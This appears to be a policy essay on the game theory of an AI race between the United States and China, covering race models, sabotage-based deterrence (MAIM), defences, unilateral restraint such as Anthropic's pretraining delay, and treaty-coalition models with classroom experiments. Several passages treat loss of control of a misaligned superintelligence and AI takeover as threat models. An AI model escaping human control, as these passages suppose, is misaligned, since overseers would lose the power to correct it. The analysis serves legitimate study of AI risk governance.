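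### Whether a second racer adds risk

In the worked example, a second racer raises the total risk from 15% to almost 28%. But the first superintelligence might prevent any other, in which case only the winner's system could cause the disaster, and the total risk would be 15% whether one state or both raced. A state facing a determined racer could then no longer make itself safer by pausing, so it would do better to race however large C was. Pausing would therefore never be dominant, and every C above 2.33 would produce an assurance game.

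The forum post makes this assumption, and also gives a joint pause no value beyond avoiding the race. It calculates that if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is an assurance game once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that the full cost of the danger arises as soon as one country accelerates. In their model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating alone exceeds this shared cost. The gain is the increase in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. In an invented example, if first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, the gain is 2. The countries then face an assurance game instead if the shared cost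 is above 2.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that in a race to move first, a catastrophe that harms everyone alike has no deterrent effect, however large it is. The harm enters every player's payoff equally and so cancels out of the condition that decides when they move. This result is compatible with the thresholds above because they concern different choices. If a rival is certain to go ahead and a second racer adds no risk, the catastrophe is equally likely whether a state races or not, so its size is irrelevant to that state's choice. The size matters when the state compares racing with a pause that both sides keep.

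Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make a race self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer joint restraint and that, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each would race only if it expected the other to.

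Their own example shows how fear could still start a race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. Racing is then less dangerous than holding back, unless good evidence of Chinese restraint lowers the 20% to below 10%.

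Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wants to dominate, or that thinks war and loss of control are unlikely, could still face a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument seriously weakens the usual case for racing, because advocates present racing as self-defence. It is less useful for predicting what governments will do.

### When one side is ahead

China's best AI models are some months behind America's, so a model with equal rivals leaves out something important. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard using four variables:

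- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when the loser of a safe race gets as much as the winner, to 1, when it gets nothing;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, again called C, compared with a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which in the formulas makes the winner harder to predict.

In Roussel and colleagues' analysis, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that observes a "moratorium" can also win, and it has no chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. This moratorium is therefore closer to slow development with every precaution than to a permanent ban, so their results are little evidence of whether states would accept such a ban.

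Depending on the variables, the two states find themselves in one of four strategic worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that both pause.
- In Preemption, both race, and this is the only stable outcome. It is most likely when the rivals are almost level.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

For two evenly matched rivals with a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units), the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. The Trust range is much wider than in the worked example, mainly because a second racer adds only about 3 percentage points of risk here, compared with almost 13 there. If the uncertainty doubles, Preemption ends at a C of about 0.8 and Safe Harmony begins at about 2.2, because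 cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less.

Subversion can occur, for example, when the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice, and C is 2. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%, and its average payoff, allowing for catastrophe, rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The frontrunner could race too, which would raise its own chance of winning from 67% back to 90%. But because it would probably win, it would also be the most likely source of a catastrophe, so racing would lower its average payoff from 0.57 to 0.47. The frontrunner therefore pauses, while the laggard races because it would probably lose if both paused.

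In this example, the laggard joins the pause only when C exceeds about 3.7, but if the loser of a safe race kept at least 36% of the prize, the laggard would pause even at a C of 2. A leading state that wants a pause may therefore need to offer a share of the benefits, because warnings about the danger may not be enough.

### A safety threshold that advances

The models so far treat the race as a single decision, although rivals can watch and respond to each other while safety research continues. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both these responses and the ongoing research. Its players are two profit-seeking firms, not states, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

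Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant rate slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above the threshold, disaster can strike at any time and generally becomes more likely as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can avoid it by pacing, which means advancing together no faster than the threshold.

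Whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. There are three regions of risk.

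| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is stable, and the firms cannot sustain pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable, and always racing is not |

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the effective hazard is 0.9, so both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down for a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. But it may not end the race, because racing can remain stable even if safety advances at almost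 full speed when risk rises in proportion to the gap.

These boundaries would be different for governments. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, while a government would presumably also care about its citizens' lives, which favours pacing. But a government may fear military defeat much more than a firm fears losing customers.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its model. With a six-month delay and safety at half of full speed, a firm that secretly raced would gain a lead of three months' full-speed development before the other could react. At low risk, pacing fails whatever the delay. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk it can survive any delay. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper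 by the same economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. It finds that if monitoring is too weak, there is a stable outcome in which both firms race until disaster, which is certain to come.

Whether transparency helps depends on what rivals can do with what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheat by racing, but only if they see the cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a leader learns only how close its rival is. An agreement might work best if it revealed whether each side is keeping to the limits but not exactly how far ahead it is.

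Abraham and colleagues add that the threat of future punishment weakens as AGI approaches, because its arrival ends the game. They divide the race into rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. If that chance is 10%, the net gain from racing for AGI counts for a ninth as much in a country's decision as the ordinary returns from current AI. At 50%, the two count equally. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI seems distant, provided steady development brings better returns in the meantime. Governments probably also worry about AGI least at that stage. Root (2026) models the American and Chinese paths to AGI as a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

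### What leaders believe and who decides

Leaders act on the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the real one. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also quote President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he sees the winner's advantage as very large. A leader who sees a large prize and little danger is in a prisoner's dilemma at best, whatever the experts think. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American rush to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

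Different beliefs can prevent restraint even between equally capable rivals that agree on how bad a disaster would be. In the worked example, suppose C is 4 for both governments, but one puts each racer's risk at 15% and the other at 5%. The first will pause whatever its rival does, but the second will race regardless, because at a 5% risk racing is dominant until C reaches 9. A treaty would not solve this unless it changed the second government's payoffs or its estimate of the risk.

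Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control, C, is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite warnings from leading researchers, polls of the public, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it does not show that any government's C has passed the point at which it would pause, because signing a declaration is easy for a government and none of these steps required anyone to slow down.

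The people who decide whether a country races may also value the outcomes differently from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government has to think about the next election, which may reward choices that harm the country in the long run. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a downside of winning, and for most citizens it would be. But the officials and executives who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit, so racing could be attractive to them even if the country as a whole would do better to pause.

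The 15% figure is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. They cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Typical estimates for human extinction are around 5%, while an earlier survey's estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a reasonable value within this range and warn that the surveys are very uncertain. The choice greatly affects the results. In the worked example, lowering the risk to 5% raises the two thresholds from 2.33 and 2.83 to 9 and 9.5, while raising it to 30% lowers them to about 0.67 and 1.17. The survey figures also describe the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas the models need an estimate of how much of that danger a pause would remove.

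## Judging the substitutes for an agreement

A state could do without a negotiated agreement if something else protected it equally well. It might win the AI race and dictate terms, deter its rivals from dangerous projects, defend itself against whatever they do, or show restraint and hope that they do the same.

### Winning first and setting the terms

The best-known case for dominance is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly for safety. As Rendall and colleagues describe the plan, a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to pause and solve safety problems, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan is attractive because the leader would not have to trust anyone's promises while the danger was growing.

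More recent advocates treat a lead mainly as leverage. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. He recalls that at such talks in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24, since China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He believes that if China were far behind and afraid of American models, it would accept limits it now refuses and keep to them for fear of being caught.

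Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to keep the lead but puts more weight on diplomacy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supports coordinating with China on safety alongside export controls, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The lead required depends on how long the safety work takes and how far ahead the leader must still be at the end. If the leader wants to finish three months ahead, an eight-month lead leaves five months for safety work, and a 24-month lead leaves 21. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). McGuire's most hopeful figure would therefore be enough by Amodei's estimate but not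 by Lifland's, and today's lead would be too short by either.

A lead might also grow on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the first state to fully automate AI research could leap ahead of a rival that had been only months behind. But a state that automates its research at full speed is not using its lead to be careful, and Hendrycks and Khoja think this is when it is most likely to lose control of its AI.

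Rivals might attack the leader before it builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China would start a preventive war: its leaders may not believe in superintelligence, an attack might fail, and the United States has nuclear weapons. They think the danger would be greatest if an American system were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Such a crisis could also turn into a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

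McGuire's theory of leverage has a mixed record. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing in 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union was then far behind, with about 4,000 warheads to America's 28,000. But it kept building after it signed, and by the late 1970s it had more warheads than the United States. In the race models, an AI laggard that expects to lose may also keep racing unless the leader offers it a share of the benefits, and McGuire's plan offers China very little.

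Even a complete victory would leave the winner with a system it might not be able to control. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so the winner would have to police the world indefinitely or reach an agreement with other countries. McGuire himself says that keeping AI-designed biological weapons from terrorists will require cooperation in the long run, so his strategy postpones an agreement in the hope of better terms.

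### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect states that fear a rival's superintelligence to sabotage any project that seems close to succeeding, by means ranging from covert interference to open attack. If every government expects its project to be sabotaged, none has much reason to pursue superintelligence.

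MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. They also argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt, because it depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that mutual deterrence would have the advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

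The threat works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that governments can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior American officials with how much it had achieved with modest resources. A state could similarly miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary expansion of cloud computing for a bid for dominance.

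False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a dangerous project in one year out of 20, and that a state's spies notice 90% of such projects but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over a century, they would raise an average of 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones. A state that acted on every alarm would be attacking a harmless project about two-thirds of the time. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the mistakes, but a government that feared a sudden breakthrough might not dare to wait.

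Critics also doubt that anyone could draw a usable red line, meaning a limit that triggers the response when crossed. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to forestall advanced AI altogether, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as a state could react. It adds that automation increases gradually, so a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also think a red line can be vague. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested the limit.

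The reply about vagueness is weaker than the one about timing. An observer may not recognise automated research in a foreign company even while it is happening, whereas a power grid failure is obvious to everyone. The two sides could discuss their limits and let inspectors in, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. But MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular, because a state is supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, yet it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

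Sabotage also risks escalation. MIRI expects it to delay a project without ending it, because developers can go back to an earlier version and start again. In the war games it describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Delay alone may not deter a government that hopes for world dominance or fears subjugation, so the threat would have to extend to targets outside AI, which would raise the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became hard to sabotage in other ways, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, conclude that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective.

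Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and would be worse without agreed steps of escalation. They may be right. But they also say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they describe deterrence as a path towards cooperation. For the few years when frontier projects are still large and easy to spot, fear of sabotage could slow both sides and make inspections more attractive. Deterrence is a poor permanent arrangement, and a state with a weak AI industry could upset it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models.

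Deterrence has a much longer record with nuclear weapons, and no nuclear war has occurred since 1945. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless call its eventual failure a near-certainty. This follows only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 39%, but if states keep halving that yearly risk every decade, the total chance of failure never reaches 10%. Deterrence is even less effective against pathogens. A threat of retaliation cannot prevent a laboratory accident, and it does little to deter a terrorist group with no territory to lose.

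### Defences and what outruns them

The great advantage of defence is that a country can start alone, without other countries' permission and without having to trust them. Defence also protects against accidents and against terrorists, whom a treaty between governments would not bind.

Vaccines are the most familiar example. In 2020, regulators first approved an mRNA vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the coronavirus genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even 100 days might be too slow for an engineered pathogen that spread before anyone noticed it. If infections doubled every four days, 100 unnoticed cases would in theory grow to more than three billion in that time.

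Protective equipment can work sooner because it doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen. If each patient would normally infect three others, and masks, clean air and distance prevent 70% of those infections, each patient infects an average of only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. Essential workers would need good respirators stockpiled in advance and would have to wear them properly for months. A rich country could do this, but the pathogen would continue to circulate among its much less protected neighbours.

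A well-stocked refuge on a remote island could keep a few thousand people alive through a plague or a nuclear winter, and one country could build it without help from others. Such a shelter would reduce the risk of human extinction but do almost nothing for the billions of people outside. Shelters are therefore a better substitute for an agreement when the aim is to prevent existential catastrophe than when it is to prevent global catastrophe in general.

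Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a threat that defences can't keep up with. If 1,000 warheads were launched and interceptors stopped 95% of them, which no existing system could do, 50 would still arrive. The attacker could also add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Good missile defences also alarm a state's rivals, because the state might feel freer to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

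Defence is more promising for software in some ways, since a developer can send a fix to every user at almost no cost. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. But hospitals and power companies often install fixes late, and an attacker needs only one flaw they have missed. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed to learn whether developers can steer AI so that it favours defenders. They see little chance of defending against a misaligned superintelligence once it exists, and compare people trying to control one to small children trying to control an adult.

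Resilience could still make a race less frantic. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to avoid an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI wins everything. A country that could ride out a rival's success would have less reason to race or attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which require the rival's cooperation.

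### Holding back without a deal

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. He also ordered about 500 short-range weapons off ships and submarines, and took the bomber force and 450 long-range missiles off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later, promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, to remove short-range weapons from ships, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises on behalf of Russia.

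Estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, while most estimates of Russia's stock today are between 1,000 and 2,000. The American and Soviet governments therefore removed more warheads by exchanging announcements than many treaties have, and did it much faster. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

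Conditions were unusually favourable. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the armies no longer needed nuclear shells for a battle in Germany, and both leaders feared losing track of weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. Each side also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so it would have lost little if the other had cheated. The promises had no legal force and neither side could inspect the other's warheads, so cheating was possible. The US State Department has since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. The Soviet Union had responded less honestly to President Nixon's earlier renunciation of biological weapons, secretly breaking the treaty it led to.

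The most prominent recent example of unilateral restraint in AI comes from a company, Anthropic. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

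*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so much shorter than the pause mainly because only one training run is paused while the company's other research continues.

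Other proposals would provide more time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
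|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the start of very rapid AI progress |

These figures give a sense of scale, but they are not independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and they measure delays to somewhat different milestones. Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up something more durable.

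Unlike with Bush's announcement, people outside Anthropic cannot easily judge how much the company gave up by its delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic has started working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, which could help settle such questions. But even a competitor that fully believed Anthropic could respond by catching up.

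Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This resembles what Bush did, but the United States would be risking much more than a stock of unwanted artillery shells. It would use up a lead of perhaps eight months to find out whether China would reciprocate.

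Some unilateral steps carry almost no disadvantage for the state that takes them. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a similar reason to share methods of AI alignment. Sharing them makes a race safer without ending it, although states would be less willing to share a method that also made models more useful.

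### The fear of a cartel or a global despotism

None of these substitutes covers all the dangers, so the case for an agreement remains, but an agreement could itself be dangerous. Bryan Caplan argues that a world government would be largely safe from what has ended totalitarian regimes in the past. Some lost wars to outsiders, and in others new leaders lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that people lived better elsewhere. He wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". Bostrom, who is more sympathetic to global governance, also counts a stable and repressive world regime as an existential risk.

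Caplan's fear of a lasting totalitarian world government applies much less to a pact between great powers than to dominance, the first of the substitutes. He put the chance that such a government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, but at only 0.1% if the number does not fall. These numbers are little more than intuition. Still, an arms-control treaty leaves its parties independent, armed, and usually free to withdraw, while dominance aims to leave one state that nobody can resist.

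The charge that coordination would create a cartel is harder to answer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states as nuclear powers and asked all others to forgo nuclear weapons, in return for a promise of disarmament that the five have not fulfilled. An AI agreement could similarly protect the lead of American and Chinese companies while denying other countries the benefits. It might also need enforcement against states that never joined, which to them would look very much like rule by a cartel. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for a moratorium whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

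Negotiators could reduce the danger by limiting an agreement to a few large facilities, giving it an end date and offering outsiders a share of the benefits. Inspectors can check the biggest data centres without reading anyone's messages. But these protections work best while the dangerous technology is expensive and rare. If people became able to cause a catastrophe with a small laboratory or an ordinary computer, a narrow agreement would no longer prevent it, and governments would be left with the mass surveillance that Bostrom considers. China and Russia already monitor their citizens extensively and might welcome a justification for it.

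## Counting how many states must take part

An agreement needs enough members to remove the danger, but every extra member is another government that might do better outside the agreement. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to get what all their members want, because members are more tempted to free ride when nobody's contribution makes much difference. In a small group, the others notice when one member stops contributing and can respond.

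Olson gave no formal proof. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) supplied one for states, which have no court that can force them to join a treaty or keep to it. An agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or cheating. Barrett adds that the other members must prefer carrying out a threatened punishment to overlooking the offence, because otherwise nobody will believe the threat.

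### Four states and a contribution that costs 2.5

Suppose each of four states can contribute to a global public good. Contributing takes 2.5 from a state's payoff and adds 1 to every state's payoff, including its own. A state that contributes is therefore 1.5 worse off than if it had not, whatever the others do. But each state gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 if all four contribute and 0 if none does.

If one state then leaves, it contributes nothing but still gets 3 from the others' contributions, while the other three get 0.5 each. They could threaten to stop contributing, which would reduce the deserter's payoff to 0, but doing so would also reduce their own payoffs to 0. The deserter can therefore safely ignore the threat, so a coalition of four is unstable.

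A coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 if they kept contributing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. The fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 3 outside and would get 1.5 inside. In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of a contribution's cost to the benefit it gives each state. Here that ratio is 2.5, so the number is three. Barrett finds the same limit when the states face each other indefinitely and care greatly about the future.

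Changing the cost changes the size of the stable coalition.

| Cost of a contribution | Total gain if all four contribute | Stable coalition | Total gain it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 2 states | 5 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 3 states | 4.5 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 4 states | 2 |

All four states cooperate only when they gain little from it. When contributing is a small burden, two states will keep contributing on their own, so the other two can safely stay out. Barrett concludes that the world's roughly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small. In his model, two countries can always sustain it if no others are involved, because neither has anyone to free ride on.

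This result is about whether states join a treaty, rather than whether they comply with it. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that states generally comply with treaties they have signed. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their view that devising sanctions for treaties is "largely a waste of time". Barrett assumed full compliance for the sake of argument and still got a coalition of three in cases like this one, because no norm obliges a state to sign. He also argues that an agreement able to deter members from leaving will deter cheating without further measures, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. But he assumes that every state can see what the others do, which is not true of a secret weapons laboratory. He also assumes that states are identical, whereas a real great power may gain enough from its own contribution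 to make it whatever the others do.

### A catastrophe that only four contributions avert

Now suppose that each state also loses 10 unless all four contribute. A state that leaves gets 3 − 10 = −7 instead of 1.5, so all four stay in the coalition. Any loss above 1.5 would be enough to keep them in, because a state would otherwise gain 1.5 by leaving. But nobody contributing is also stable, since a state that contributed alone would still suffer the catastrophe. The added loss has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett 2012) finds that treaties can easily coordinate states in such a case, provided that the states know the threshold and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs.

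The number of states still matters, because each must trust all the others to contribute. In the example, a state does better by contributing if there is at least a 15% chance that the other three all will. If they decide independently, each must be at least 53% likely to contribute. If the same stakes applied to 200 states and one state's failure to contribute could ruin the effort, each of the other 199 would have to be more than 99% likely to contribute.

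Uncertainty about the threshold can bring free riding back. Suppose each state would lose 5 in a catastrophe, and the number of contributions needed to avert it is equally likely to be one, two, three or four. Each contribution lowers the chance of catastrophe by 25 percentage points, which is worth 1.25 to the contributing state. Contributing means giving up 1.5, so no state contributes. If the loss were 10, contributing would still be worthwhile. Uncertainty about the size of the loss undermines cooperation less, because a state can act on the average loss.

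### What students did when they shared a threshold

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups could reach a shared threshold. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total fell short of €120, every member risked losing the money they had kept. When that risk was 90%, a player who paid a fair share in a group that reached the target kept €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody paid. Even so, only half of the groups facing that risk reached the target.

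Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and varied what they knew about the game. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. In some groups the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, and in some the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower threshold ranges in 2014.

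| Experiment | Condition | Groups that reached the threshold, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 2008 | 90% risk of loss | 5 |
| | 50% risk | 1 |
| | 10% risk | 0 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | Known threshold and loss | 8 |
| | Known threshold, uncertain loss | 10 |
| | Threshold between 100 and 200 | 0 |
| | Uncertain threshold and loss | 0 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014 | Threshold between 135 and 165 | 0 |
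| | Threshold between 140 and 160 | 0 |
| | Threshold between 145 and 155 | 4 |

With a known threshold, 98% of students in the 2012 experiment contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two failures each happened because a single student broke a pledge. When the threshold was uncertain, the groups proposed higher targets but bought only about half as many chips, and most students broke their pledges. Barrett (2016) reports that in a later experiment, groups that reviewed each other's pledges set higher targets and pledged more but did not contribute more.

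Hurlstone and colleagues returned to groups of six playing ten rounds, so that players could react to each other. With a known threshold, groups had an average 90% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. In some groups, a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, and the chance rose to 61%, although with so few groups the difference could be due to luck. These groups would have been completely safe if each player had paid an average of about $2 more, but only a fifth of them paid enough.

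The pattern probably carries over to governments better than the success rates do. Theory predicted, based on incentives that governments share, that an uncertain threshold would do more harm than an uncertain loss. But the students risked small sums, had equal wealth and did not fear each other. One player could also make up for another's shortfall, which states cannot do when the public good is mutual restraint. Governments have some advantages over the students, since they can negotiate for years and attach penalties to their promises.

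Existential risk adds two difficulties. First, Anna Dreber, a Harvard researcher, told IPS that groups that failed in Milinski's game might do better if they played again, but humanity could not try again after going extinct. Second, much of the benefit of preventing extinction would go to people not yet born. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski's team in which players cooperated less when the reward was weeks away, and less still when it would go to future generations.

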